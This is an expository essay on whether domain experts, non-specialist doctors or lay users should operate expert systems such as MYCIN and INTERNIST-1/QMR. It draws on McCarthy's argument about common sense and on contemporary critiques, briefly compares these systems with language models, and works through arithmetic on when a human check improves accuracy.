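# Who should operate an expert system: domain experts, lay users and the human expert in the loop

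## Expert systems and the people who use them

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in one field, using knowledge its builders collected from human experts. The classic ones date from the 1970s and 1980s and store that knowledge as if-then rules. Hospitals and companies had them built to diagnose infections, configure computers to a customer's order or interpret measurements from oil wells. Each system needs an operator to enter the facts of a case, read the advice and decide whether to act on it. Operators range from experts in the field to people with no training in it.

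In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) wrote that MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis, did reasonably well provided that its user had common sense and understood its limitations. MYCIN is the usual textbook example of an expert system, and its builders at Stanford documented it in unusual detail.

MYCIN's developers chose antibiotic treatment as its task because doctors were handling it badly. A laboratory needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify a bacterium, and a very ill patient cannot wait that long, so the doctor has to make a good guess at the right drug from partial evidence. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the team's book on the project, cites a 1972 study of a community hospital in which a panel of experts judged 13% of antibiotic treatments rational and 66% clearly irrational.

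### How MYCIN reached its advice

The program's two main parts are a knowledge base, which stores rules and facts about infections, and an inference engine, which applies them to the case. The engine mostly works backwards from a goal, such as finding out which organisms need treatment. It picks out the rules whose conclusions bear on that goal and checks their conditions. If a condition depends on another rule, the engine goes back another step to check that rule. If only the operator knows whether a condition is met, the program displays a question on the screen.

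*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a whole session about a real Stanford patient, a 34-year-old man with signs of meningitis, whose doctors did not use the program to choose his treatment. The operator answered each of 43 numbered prompts, on subjects such as cultures, chest X-ray, spinal fluid cell counts and earlier surgery, with a word, a number or "unknown". At prompt 39, about burns, the operator typed WHY, and the program printed the rule that had produced the question. The rule was that if the infection to be treated is bacterial meningitis, the stained sample of spinal fluid showed no organisms, and the patient has serious burns, then there is some evidence (0.5) that the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is among the causes. A second WHY displayed the rule one level higher, which required a list of likely organisms to select a drug. Another command,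 HOW, displayed the rules or answers from which the program had derived a fact.

The 0.5 is a certainty factor. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, defines it as a number between −1 and +1 that modifies the strength of a rule's inference. For positive values, the team asked its medical experts how much more strongly they believed a conclusion *h* once they knew the evidence *e*. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, gives the quantity that their answers roughly approximate:

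(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

Here P(h) is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence and P(h|e) is the probability after it. Evidence that raises a probability from 0.2 to 0.6 closes half the distance to certainty, so it gets a factor of 0.5. An operator would be wrong to read that figure as an even chance. Support from several rules accumulates. In the sample session, one rule put *E. coli* at 0.74 and another raised it to 0.93. The builders later conceded that their derivation from probability theory was flawed. They came to regard each factor as a measure of how important it was to act on a conclusion, combining likelihood with the danger of leaving an organism untreated. The factors sorted organisms into rough groups, and the order within a group meant little.

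In the sample session, the program listed four bacteria that the man's treatment should cover. It recommended ampicillin with gentamicin, at doses calculated from his weight, and warned against mixing the two in one intravenous bottle. The operator then ruled out ampicillin to see the alternative, which was penicillin with gentamicin.

### The explicit domain and its edge

That session used only a closed set of terms. An expert system's explicit domain is the stated set of things and questions it has knowledge about, and for MYCIN one can write it down. *Major Lessons from This Work* counts 120 organisms, 450 rules and about 1,000 further facts in tables. An operator could type two question marks at a prompt to list every answer the program would recognise there.

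McCarthy noted that MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. The word "hospital" does occur in the sample session, where prompt 35 is about whether the patient caught his meningitis in one. But MYCIN attaches the yes-or-no answer to the infection and uses it only to adjust the list of likely bacteria. In Shortliffe's description, a consultation can contain several cultures, organisms and drugs but only one patient, so the program could not compare two cases, and McCarthy thought it would be hard to modify it to learn from experience.

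McCarthy called such programs brittle, meaning that they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually give no warning when they are used outside it. MYCIN sometimes did give a warning. It was finished before medicine understood Legionnaires' disease, and an operator who entered an unfamiliar bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response", which was crude but could not be mistaken for advice.

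Failures within the vocabulary were harder to see. McCarthy once told MYCIN that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the fluid around a foetus, and the program accepted the entry. For a patient with cholera, it recommended only an antibiotic, though such a patient may die before the drug can help. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, explain such failures by noting that MYCIN's rules link symptoms directly to diseases, with no model of how a disease produces symptoms or how a treatment cures it, and that programs of this type often do not state where their knowledge stops applying. The printed list showed an operator which words the program would accept, but to judge whether its advice was sound in every case those words could describe, the operator had to consult the documentation or rely on a knowledge of medicine.

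### A good adviser that no hospital adopted

MYCIN's advice was good within its domain. The Stanford team tested it three times. *The Problem of Evaluation* recounts the first two tests, in which specialists reviewed the program's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood. The specialists knew the advice came from a computer. Approval was about 75% both times. The team could not tell whether this was a good result, because nobody knew how often specialists approve of each other's prescriptions, and the reviewers in the first test seemed to hold the program to a stricter standard than they would a colleague.

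The third test, described in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), removed both problems. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods selected ten varied and difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. The team ran MYCIN on written summaries of these cases and gave the same summaries to seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. The treatment each patient had actually received was the tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions then graded all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that a program had written some of them. A prescription counted as acceptable if the grader would have given the same treatment or thought it a reasonable alternative.

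| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases accepted by a majority of graders (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five infectious-disease faculty (mean) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

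MYCIN scored highest, with 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 against 50 for the best faculty member. By the majority count, the doctors at the county hospital matched MYCIN, but they did so by prescribing more: in six of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are few. Yu is also listed as an author of the rules, which would be more worrying if the study had not used blinding and outside graders. It is fair to say that MYCIN did as well as specialists on hard cases of one disease.

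However, the trial had no operator in the full sense. The input came from complete summaries, and no treating physician had to choose what to enter, notice odd answers, or decide whether to follow the advice. The trial therefore tested only the program and did not show how well a doctor using MYCIN would have done.

MYCIN never entered routine care. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* attributes this mostly to mundane obstacles. A doctor would have had to find a terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held, and a consultation on a busy machine could take half an hour or an hour. Most physicians were also content with the way they chose antibiotics. The team stopped developing the knowledge base in 1978, and within five years new drugs had made it badly out of date. McCarthy asked specialists whether the program could be sold to doctors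 for their own computers. Some would have allowed it if somebody kept the knowledge current. Others thought it was fit only for experiments, because it did not detect when a case was beyond its limits.

### Who supplies the knowledge and who operates the program

The "expert" in "expert system" is the person whose knowledge went into it. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes engineers helping experts to build a system "that others later use to get advice". Experts might run the program to test it, but the builders did not expect them to use it routinely. A system can therefore contain first-rate knowledge even if its operator has little of it.

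Some expert systems went to specialists, or domain experts, who are trained and practised in the field the system advises on. Xerox built Pride for engineers who design the paper path inside copying machines. It checked a design against a large set of constraints, proposed changes, and asked the engineer for guidance when it had no more to propose. Bobrow and his co-authors report that in one test Pride found flaws in a design and suggested another that avoided them. A specialist gains mainly thoroughness from such a program, since he could have checked any single step himself. Even the Xerox engineers did not fit the category perfectly, because they specialised in different technologies and Pride was partly meant to give them knowledge that they lacked and colleagues in another division had.

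MYCIN was meant to stand in for infectious-disease consultants when a doctor outside the specialty could not reach one. Buchanan, in *Expert Systems*, gives the example of a rural practitioner who sees few unusual disorders and could use the knowledge of a university medical centre. He adds that people were using expert systems more as "intelligent assistants" than as replacements for technicians or experts. Non-specialist doctors can examine the patient, order the right tests, understand the program's questions and see when a recommendation ignores something urgent. They consult the program because they know less about treating rare organisms, so they are also less able to tell whether it has chosen the right drug for one. This makes them vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice or to miss what it failed to flag. MYCIN's explanation commands were partly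 meant to help doctors judge its advice. Its builders believed that physicians, who carry the legal responsibility, would not act on a recommendation they could not examine.

The doctor operating the system is an expert in medicine but not in infectious disease, so whether the doctor counts as an expert depends on how broadly the field is defined. McCarthy's remark about common sense and limitations refers to this doctor, which implies that the operator doesn't need to have mastered the specialty.

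Lay users have no training in the field and consult the system about their own cases. MYCIN was not designed for them. Its instructions assumed that the user had a patient, and its questions called for spinal fluid counts and signs that a physician had observed. *Major Lessons from This Work* says that this way of consulting "assumes a cooperative and knowledgeable user" and that the builders knew of no safeguard against malice or ignorance. People without medical training, including one of the book's authors, did try the program, and they made errors much like the one with the amniotic fluid because they did not know medicine. MYCIN could not adjust to them because it had no model of its user and treated a student's question exactly like a physician's.

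### What changes with a language model

A large language model is trained on large amounts of text and answers free-form questions on almost any subject. Unlike MYCIN, it has no list of 120 organisms and no command that prints the permitted answers, because its knowledge is stored in a very large set of numbers adjusted during training rather than in separate rules that somebody wrote and signed. Its developer can make it decline certain topics, and its answers may express uncertainty, but neither identifies the subjects it has knowledge about. An operator has to infer its limits from published tests, experience with the system, or their own knowledge of the subject.

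When MYCIN's operator typed WHY, the system displayed the rule it was using at that moment. A language model asked for its reasons instead generates more text, which may be sensible without being a record of how it produced the answer.

The operator also leads the conversation with a language model, whereas MYCIN controlled it. MYCIN's operator usually had to answer 50 or 60 questions, which irritated physicians but made it difficult to leave out a fact that the rules needed. With a language model, the operator normally starts with his own description of the problem. The model's replies may include follow-up questions, but there is no fixed set that it must cover. A physician will probably mention a stiff neck and recent surgery unprompted, while a patient may not realise that they matter. MYCIN required laboratory values, which kept most such patients from reaching a recommendation, but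 a language model will answer without them.

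## The argument that an operator who knows the limits makes the system safe

MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline for cholera. McCarthy granted that this would presumably kill the bacteria. But cholera causes such heavy diarrhoea that a patient can die of dehydration within hours, and MYCIN left out the urgent treatment, which is to replace the lost water and salts.

McCarthy was not very worried about this omission, because he expected the operator to be a physician. A physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. Noticing that the advice left out something the patient needed at once takes far less knowledge than writing the whole treatment plan, since the physician does not have to know the right fluids and quantities.

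An operator could also have caught this error without knowing anything about cholera. MYCIN's builders wrote it for blood infections and meningitis, and cholera is an infection of the gut, so anyone who had read what the program was for and took it seriously would have discarded the advice. McCarthy's condition, that the user has common sense and understands the program's limitations, doesn't separate knowledge of medicine from knowledge of the program's scope. Almost anyone can learn the scope from a page of documentation, without the years it takes to learn medicine.

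McCarthy (1983) wrote in a set of working notes, *What is common sense and what programs need it*, that until programs have some general common sense, a human will have to use his own to decide whether a program is usable in a given situation. He applied this rule to the male patient with amniotic fluid, an error he considered irrelevant in practice "since the user presumably knows better". To fix it, a programmer would have to read part of the program, change several rules and add another, whereas a person just needs to be told that only pregnant females have amniotic fluid. On this reasoning, leaving such errors to the operator takes less work than finding them in the rules.

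The notes also show that he was unsure. He wondered whether MYCIN was like a Go program that looked all right as long as its opponent played reasonably but could be led into absurdity. He listed two questions for doctors who had worked with MYCIN. The first was whether the program needed to detect absurdities such as pregnant two-year-old boys, and he guessed "probably not". The second, which he left open, was whether it needed to predict the course of an illness to be useful. The cholera case depends on this second question, because a program that cannot represent death cannot work out that the patient will die before the treatment ends.

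Some specialists considered MYCIN fit only for experiments. McCarthy replied that this depended partly on whether one trusts the doctor to understand the documentation. He wrote that programmers always come to believe that their users are idiots, and that this belief might partly explain the opinion that doctors would be misled.

The reply explains why somebody might hold the opinion, but it does not show that the opinion is wrong. An intelligent doctor may still be in a hurry, and documentation can list only the limits that its writers know about. McCarthy found the amniotic fluid error by trying the program himself. He conceded that the program might need some common sense, even in a field as narrow as MYCIN's.

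### The steps of the argument

McCarthy gave his argument in one sentence and a couple of examples. Set out in full, it needs five claims:

1. The system gives good advice on cases inside its explicit domain.
2. When a case falls outside that domain, the system gives advice anyway and does not warn anyone.
3. A competent operator notices that the case is outside the domain, or that the advice does not suit the patient.
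4. The operator then overrides the advice and does something better.
5. A lay user neither notices the problem nor knows what to do instead.

If the claims about the system and the competent operator all hold, bad advice does little harm when the operator is competent. The claim about lay users is weaker than it looks, because a patient who senses that something is wrong with the advice can override it by seeing a doctor. Most of the argument therefore depends on which users notice that advice is bad.

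In 1985 an artificial intelligence conference in Los Angeles held a panel called *Expert Systems: How Far Can They Go?* Terry Winograd of Stanford chaired it and spoke, along with Randall Davis of MIT, Brian Smith of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and Stuart Dreyfus of Berkeley. *AI Magazine* published the transcripts in two parts in 1989. Each speaker made a point that challenges at least one of the five claims.

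### Failures inside the domain

Bobrow and colleagues attribute the success of many expert systems to their narrow focus, so an operator can reasonably expect good advice inside the domain. Their example of a payroll program shows what a builder gives up by widening that focus. An ordinary payroll program embodies knowledge of accounting and taxes but has a very limited range. If it were built as a knowledge-based system instead, a clerk could ask it hypothetical questions, such as how the tax would change with two more deductions. The clerk would also have many more chances to ask for something the system cannot do, and somebody would have to judge which questions are still safe to ask.

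Davis, who had worked on MYCIN, told the panel that rule-based systems are bound to fail occasionally. A rule records a pattern that an expert has found to hold in most cases, and the patient at hand may be an exception. Two sensible rules may also combine in a way that neither author foresaw. These failures happen on cases that the system's builders meant it to handle.

In the blinded meningitis trial, three of MYCIN's ten treatments did not get majority approval from the graders. Knowing the program's limits would not have warned an operator about those three, because meningitis was within the limits.

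Only someone with medical knowledge could have caught the errors in McCarthy's two examples, and both are obvious to any doctor, who knows that men have no amniotic fluid and that severe diarrhoea is dangerous. Many of the doctors who needed MYCIN most would miss a subtler error, such as a plausible antibiotic that doesn't cover one of the likely bacteria.

A doctor may still do better with MYCIN than without it. Doctors also choose some wrong drugs on their own, and errors they would have made anyway can't be attributed to the program. But operators who know the program's limits can protect the patient only from errors they can recognise, so "safe" is too strong a word.

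### Noticing the edge

Smith argued that there is no method for detecting when a model has stopped fitting the world. Every program works on a model, a selection of the objects and properties its builders thought relevant. Programmers can check that the program handles the model correctly, but the program cannot compare the model with the patient because all its information about the patient comes through the model.

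For example, INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis across all of internal medicine, had no way to record the order in which symptoms appeared. It was developed at the University of Pittsburgh from the early 1970s. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, Miller (2010), one of its developers, describes two patients whom the program could barely tell apart. The first has acute appendicitis. His pain starts around the navel, moves to the lower right of the abdomen several hours later, and is followed within hours by fever. The second has Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. She has had pain in the lower right and fever for a long time, and the pain around the navel comes later. A doctor would have entered identical findings for both, except for "abdomen pain acute" in the first case and "abdomen pain chronic" in the second.

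It also had no adequate way to represent how severe a disease or a finding was, and it could not reason from anatomy, as a neurologist does when working out where a lesion must be before asking what caused it. The team identified these gaps after building the program, when they compared its output with difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in an evaluation published in 1982.

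Smith's point supports the claim that the system does not detect when it leaves its domain. It is also a problem for the claim that the operator does, since a doctor has no general method for detecting this either. But the doctor can follow how the patient's pain moves, ask when the fever began, and consider facts that the program has no entry for. This advantage depends on the doctor being attentive and knowing which facts matter.

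A patient using the program for himself has part of the same advantage, because he knows better than anyone where the pain started and when it moved. But he is unlikely to know that the movement is significant, so he has no reason to worry that the program never asked about it.

Winograd argued that the form of an expert system makes its range hard to understand. MYCIN puts its questions and conclusions in English sentences. An operator who reads well-phrased questions about fevers and cultures will easily assume that the program understands illness in general. The same content in a table of bacteria and drugs would not give that impression.

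A few years later, a British reviewer of *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems* made a similar complaint. A working party of the Council for Science and Society, a charity that studied the social effects of technology, had published the book in 1989. In a review printed with others under the heading *Book reviews*, the reviewer wrote that builders deliberately make expert systems appear natural and human, which makes their output more plausible than that of conventional programs and more disturbing when it is wrong. The reviewer also doubted the value of displaying the system's chain of reasoning, because few users would be able to evaluate it and the rest would only be more inclined to think the system was right.

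The reviewer offered no measurements, and the doubt applies to some users more than others. A doctor can check MYCIN's rule about burns and *Pseudomonas* against experience or a textbook. Someone who has never heard of *Pseudomonas* learns from the same display only that the program has a reason. The display, which the builders intended to aid the doctor's judgement, may therefore make a lay user more credulous.

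Documenting the limits has a similar weakness for lay users, though not in every field. A manual could tell a patient that MYCIN is only for blood infections and meningitis, but a man with a fever does not know whether there are bacteria in his blood. He would need a blood culture and a doctor to order it, so he cannot apply the written limit until someone has done much of the diagnosis. By contrast, most people could apply a tax program's warning that it does not cover foreign income, because they know whether they have any. Lay users can respect a limit if it is stated in terms they can check themselves, and medical limits are often not of that kind.

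### What the operator contributes before any advice appears

So far, the operator's task has been to accept or reject the program's recommendation. Stuart Dreyfus drew attention to an earlier task, interpreting the situation. He thought a system could be competent if people supplied that interpretation.

MYCIN's rule about serious burns depends on someone looking at the patient's skin and deciding whether the burns are serious. The program receives only the answer, and if that answer is wrong, MYCIN will correctly apply its rules to a false description of the patient. The Go program that interested McCarthy also depended on sensible input. Its weaknesses stayed hidden while it faced sensible moves, just as MYCIN's stay hidden when a physician enters a sensible case.

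In their 1985 paper *Where's the Expertise*, the sociologist Harry Collins and his co-authors Green and Draper argued that users bring knowledge to an expert system without noticing. A doctor who reads "serious burns" in a rule understands roughly what the rule's author meant because both trained in the same profession, and the doctor does not think of this understanding as a contribution.

Collins and colleagues at the University of Bath tried to build an expert system to teach people to grow specialised semiconductor crystals, and he made it a central case in his 1990 book *Artificial Experts*. Ennals, in *Book Reviews*, highlights the book's distinction between extracting the rules of a craft for a text or a program and learning to practise the craft. An expert system contains what experts can say about their knowledge, and Collins thought that much knowledge cannot be put into words.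 He concluded that the missing knowledge causes insoluble problems only if people expect non-experts to use the system, since an expert user already has it. Ennals remarked drily that this conclusion would be a problem for commercial developers.

Collins's account makes a stronger case against lay operators than McCarthy's does. In McCarthy's version, the lay user receives the same advice as the physician but fails to see what is wrong with it, whereas in Collins's he often receives worse advice because he has misdescribed the case. Collins's account also gives another reason for caution about MYCIN's blinded trial, since whoever wrote the clinical summaries had already decided what was worth recording.

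Calling the problem "insoluble" may go too far. A designer who knows that lay users will misjudge "serious" can instead ask whether the burn has blistered, or whether it is larger than the patient's palm. Each rewording moves a little of the expert's unspoken knowledge into the program, but this works only as far as experts can say what they look for. In *Expert Systems: Shortcut to Artificial Intelligence?*, an article for home computer owners, Yakal (1985) interviewed Paul Smolensky, a researcher at the University of California at San Diego, who thought that they mostly cannot. He told her that expertise comes largely from intuition, which experts cannot access by examining their own thinking and which no amount of questioning will extract.

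Both are probably right, but about different questions. It is easy to ask about the size of a burn, but much harder to write a question that gets a worried parent to report what an experienced paediatrician means by a child who "looks ill".

### From oracle to toolkit

In the original version of INTERNIST-1, a physician described the whole case and then waited for a diagnosis. Miller recounts that this took 60 to 90 minutes, because the physician had to translate the case into terms from a vocabulary of about 5,000 findings, type them in and wait while the program slowly processed them.

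Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, blamed this ambitious model in part for the poor acceptance of diagnostic expert systems. The team had realised that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic abilities when they meet a difficult case. Most need help with a particular step, but the oracle model required them to hand over the whole diagnosis.

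The successor, Quick Medical Reference or QMR, ran on a personal computer in the doctor's office and used the same store of knowledge. It listed an average of 85 findings for each disease, each with two numbers. The first, from 0 to 5, indicated how strongly the finding suggests the disease. The second, from 1 to 5, indicated how often patients with the disease have the finding. Jaundice, for instance, had a 1 and a 3 for alcoholic hepatitis, because the disease is an unusual cause of jaundice but roughly half of patients with it are jaundiced.

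A doctor could use this material in several ways, most of which took between a few seconds and a few minutes:

- Look up a disease directly, to see its most common findings or which other diseases resemble it.
- Enter a handful of findings and get a ranked list. Fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low proportion of red cells in the blood produced 135 possibilities, with subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining, at the top.
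- Propose a diagnosis and have the program criticise it. QMR then listed the findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were absent, and those worth checking next.
- Enter a known disease, such as diabetes, to get the findings that would reveal its complications in the eyes, kidneys or heart.

QMR's most elaborate level was still a full consultation in the style of INTERNIST-1, but the doctor decided whether to use it. This builds McCarthy's condition into the design. With the oracle, the doctor used his judgement when he typed in the case and again when the answer arrived an hour later. With QMR, he started from a question of his own and assessed each answer before asking the next question, so he was likely to question a wrong answer early.

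One drawback of a program that answers the doctor's questions is that it follows the doctor's line of thought. A doctor who has never considered a disease will not ask QMR to criticise it as a diagnosis. An oracle that goes through the complete case may raise that disease unprompted, which was a good reason to keep the full consultation available.

The change makes matters worse for a lay user. A list of 135 diseases is useful to someone who can quickly rule out most of them. A patient may not know the size of his spleen, which is one of the four findings. If he does enter all four, he will see acute leukaemia on the list and not know how seriously to take it. He would also need to have a diagnosis already to use the criticism function.

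Miller's reasons for the change were mostly about time and usefulness, and he does not claim that doctors made fewer mistakes with the toolkit than with the oracle. He does give a principled reason for keeping the physician in charge, which is that diagnosis unfolds over time. The doctor hears part of the patient's life story, orders a test, waits, and sometimes tries a treatment to see whether it works. Miller therefore thinks society should treat computer diagnosis only as an adjunct to the clinician.

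If the roles were reversed, with the human gathering the evidence and the computer drawing the conclusion, the human would still need enough medical knowledge to know what counts as evidence. Which facts a doctor looks for depends on what he already suspects, and he revises his suspicions as each result comes in, so gathering facts is not cleanly separate from reasoning about them. The argument for reversing the roles is that doctors make plenty of mistakes in reasoning, and MYCIN's good result on written summaries lends it some support.

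### The case for giving the knowledge to anyone

Expertise is scarce, and the people who most need it often cannot get it. Durkin, in *Application of Expert Systems in the Sciences*, gives an expert system two possible roles: assisting the expert, and acting in the expert's place where expertise is lacking. The second role looks risky under McCarthy's condition, but a program could do the most good there. *Computers as sages*, written for home computer users, observed that only large institutions such as medical schools and oil companies could afford these programs, and anticipated "intelligent assistants" sold in shops alongside word processors and games.

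Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck made a more ambitious case for making expert knowledge available to anyone in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. They pointed out to readers who disliked the idea of a "mechanical doctor" that studies in England had found many people more comfortable and candid with a computer terminal than with a physician, who they felt was disapproving.

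This argument is better than it may seem, because the quality of the advice depends on how the case is described. A patient may admit to a terminal how much he drinks but never tell his doctor. The English studies were about people answering questions, though, and give no reason to think that the same people could judge the advice.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, reviewed the book with some anger in The New York Review of Books. He accepted that many patients preferred computers to doctors, but complained that nobody was asking what had gone wrong with the doctors. He thought it would be better to learn why patients' encounters with doctors fail, and fix that, than to bring in a machine. This is a fair criticism of health policy, but it is not much help to someone who needs advice this week and cannot get an appointment.

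Defenders of public access can also question McCarthy's comparison of a lay user with a physician using the same program, in which the physician naturally does better. A person who can't reach a physician is choosing between the program and nothing. The program's advice harms him only if it is worse than what he would have done otherwise, or if it stops him from looking for something better. The second is the main danger in the cholera case, since a lay user who believes that tetracycline is the whole treatment may not look for fluids.

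Some tasks also don't require anyone to interpret a situation. Yakal describes XCON, a program the computer company Digital used to configure its VAX machines to customers' orders. XCON did in about a minute work that had taken people an hour, and it saved the company more than $2.5 million a year. Weizenbaum told her that onboard computers already carried out almost all landings of wide-bodied aircraft, though nobody called them expert systems. A manufacturer can list every part it sells, and an aircraft's instruments give its height and speed as numbers. McCarthy's argument is much weaker in such cases than at a bedside, where a person must decide what the facts are.

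If programs could learn to recognise their own limits, the operator would not have to do it for them. McCarthy, who worked on common sense in computers for much of his career, would not promise that they would acquire it. In his review of *The Fifth Generation*, McCarthy (1983) agreed that systems built on expert knowledge would become more important, but he thought common sense required fundamental discoveries, which nobody can schedule. When he visited the Japanese research institute whose plans had inspired the book, he asked who was working on the problem and learned that no one was.

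The Council for Science and Society's working party looked for ways to spread expert knowledge without leaving people alone with a program. Tebbutt (1989) summarised its findings for computer dealers in *Expert systems present a moral maze*. He wrote that expert systems can make admirable assistants, especially for experts in the same field. In his examples, a social security official could use one to work through the benefit regulations for a claimant, and a Citizens Advice volunteer could use one as a reminder of what to ask a client. Neither is a lawyer, but both see many cases and would probably notice an answer that made no sense. Having such people operate the systems meets part of the demand for access, since a country can train advice workers more quickly than lawyers or doctors.

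Tebbutt also lists the ways such a system can go wrong, and they call for different kinds of operator. Its information may be false or its rules unreliable, and spotting either takes knowledge of the subject. An unexpected input may make the program go wrong, sometimes with a result so odd that anyone would question it. A term may mean something different in the system than it does to the user, which is hard for anybody to detect because the user believes he has understood the question. Finally, the people affected by a decision may not share the values built into the system. Here the client is better placed than the expert to object, which is a reason to let lay people see the advice even when somebody else operates the program.

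An operator's understanding of a system's limits is useful only if he has time to apply it. The working party was most worried about systems that control missiles, power stations or financial trading without human intervention. If every trading computer issued sell orders at the same moment, the market would collapse before a trader could react. In a nuclear emergency, too, a person may not have time to take in the necessary information.

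The public was already using advice programs. By 1985, according to Yakal, people could buy home computer software that gave advice on personal finance or health. The publishers denied that it replaced real experts, stressing that the programs were "consultants only" and that buyers should almost always seek additional help from professionals.

With this warning, the publishers accepted McCarthy's condition but left the buyer to meet it. If the buyer consulted a doctor every time, the program's mistakes would do little harm, but the buyer would still need the doctor. A buyer who consulted one only when the advice seemed doubtful would have to judge when the program had reached its limits, an ability McCarthy had assumed only in physicians.

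## When a human check improves on the system: conditions and arithmetic

An operator who second-guesses a program can add errors as well as remove them. A doctor who throws out a bad prescription helps the patient, but one who throws out a good prescription for a worse idea of his own does harm. Four quantities determine which effect is larger:

- *e*, the system's error rate
- *h*, the share of wrong outputs that the operator rejects
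- *c*, the share of those rejected outputs that he replaces with a right answer
- *f*, the share of right outputs that he replaces with a wrong answer

The operator and the system together then have an accuracy of

(1 − e)(1 − f) + e·h·c

Here (1 − e)(1 − f) is the share of cases in which the system is right and the operator leaves its output alone, and e·h·c is the share in which the system is wrong and he corrects it. The system alone has an accuracy of 1 − e, so the check helps only if e·h·c is greater than (1 − e)·f.

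Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor rejects half of a system's wrong outputs, corrects 80% of the ones he rejects, and changes 5% of the right outputs to wrong ones. A system that is 80% accurate gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong. The doctor corrects 80 of these and spoils 40 of the other 800, which raises accuracy to 84%. A system that is 98% accurate gets only 20 cases wrong. The same doctor corrects 8 of these and spoils 49 of the other 980, which lowers accuracy to 93.9%, because he has far fewer errors to find and more right answers to spoil.

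The check breaks even when the system's error rate is f / (f + h·c), which is about 11% for this doctor. The break-even rate is about 62% for a lay user who rejects 10% of wrong outputs, finds the right answer for 30% of those, and spoils 5% of right outputs. His check would therefore improve only a system that is wrong too often to be used.

The lay user's result depends heavily on the 5%. If he is more deferential and spoils only one in 200 right outputs, his break-even point falls to about 14%, close to the doctor's. But his check is then almost worthless, since it raises a system's accuracy from 80% to only 80.2%.

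Measured rates can be worse than the doctor's invented ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts objected to 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct outputs. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials, and participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Even if every override of wrong advice produced the right answer, participants would have been right in about 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI's advice.

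Counting overrides can't show whether they help. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is 66.7% accurate. If people override a third of its recommendations, the joint accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third they choose. A hospital learns very little about the value of the check if it records how often its doctors overrule the software but not who turned out to be right.

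### Knowing which outputs to check

The calculation so far gives every case the same chance of error. McCarthy's operator understands the program's limitations, so he knows that some cases are much riskier than others.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 cases fall inside the system's explicit domain, where it is 98% accurate, and 100 fall outside, where it is right only 20% of the time. On its own, the system gets 902 cases right. If the doctor checks every case at the rates assumed above, the total falls to 896, because he loses slightly more correct answers inside the domain than he gains outside it. If he accepts everything inside the domain and checks only the 100 cases outside, the total is 933.

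The doctor knows the same amount of medicine in both versions, so the improvement comes from knowing where the system's domain ends. This supports McCarthy's emphasis on understanding limitations. But the operator improves the results only if he can tell which cases lie outside the domain and accepts the system's answers in the rest, which a confident specialist may find hard.

### The operator's effect on the error rate

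An error rate depends on the operator as well as the program, because the operator enters the case. Dreyfus and Collins both stressed how much interpretation this involves, and the formula gives a rough idea of how much it could matter.

Suppose a program is right on 98% of properly described cases and 40% of badly described ones (these numbers are also invented). A doctor who describes every case properly will get 98% accuracy from it. A lay user who misdescribes three cases in ten will get about 81% from the same program.

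The lay user will also have trouble catching the errors he has caused. If he misunderstood "serious burns" when he answered the question, he will probably misunderstand it again when he judges the advice. The formula uses a single value of *h* for all errors, so it overstates his ability to catch these.

When a system is very accurate, an expert may contribute more by entering the case than by judging the output. In this example, the doctor's description alone puts him 17 points ahead of the lay user, but he would lose about four of those points if he then second-guessed the program at the rates assumed earlier. High accuracy therefore weakens the argument for letting experts override the program freely, but the program may still need an expert to describe the patient.

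### When errors differ in harm

Accuracy weights all errors equally, even though some harm patients more than others. In the cholera case, failing to replace lost fluids can kill the patient, whereas giving fluids to someone who would have recovered without them is usually much less harmful.

With the 98% accurate system, the doctor corrected 8 errors in 1,000 cases and introduced 49. His check is still worth having if a system error does more than about six times as much harm as a wrong override. For the lay user who spoils 5% of right outputs, the ratio would have to be about 80. A wrong override can also do more harm than a system error, as when a program correctly advises someone to go to hospital and he stays at home. The system's error rate then has to be higher for the check to be worthwhile.

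Checking also takes time, even if the operator never spoils a right answer. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who looks for a defect in an AI draft and always repairs it properly if he finds it. In its example, finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed defect takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time only if the error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

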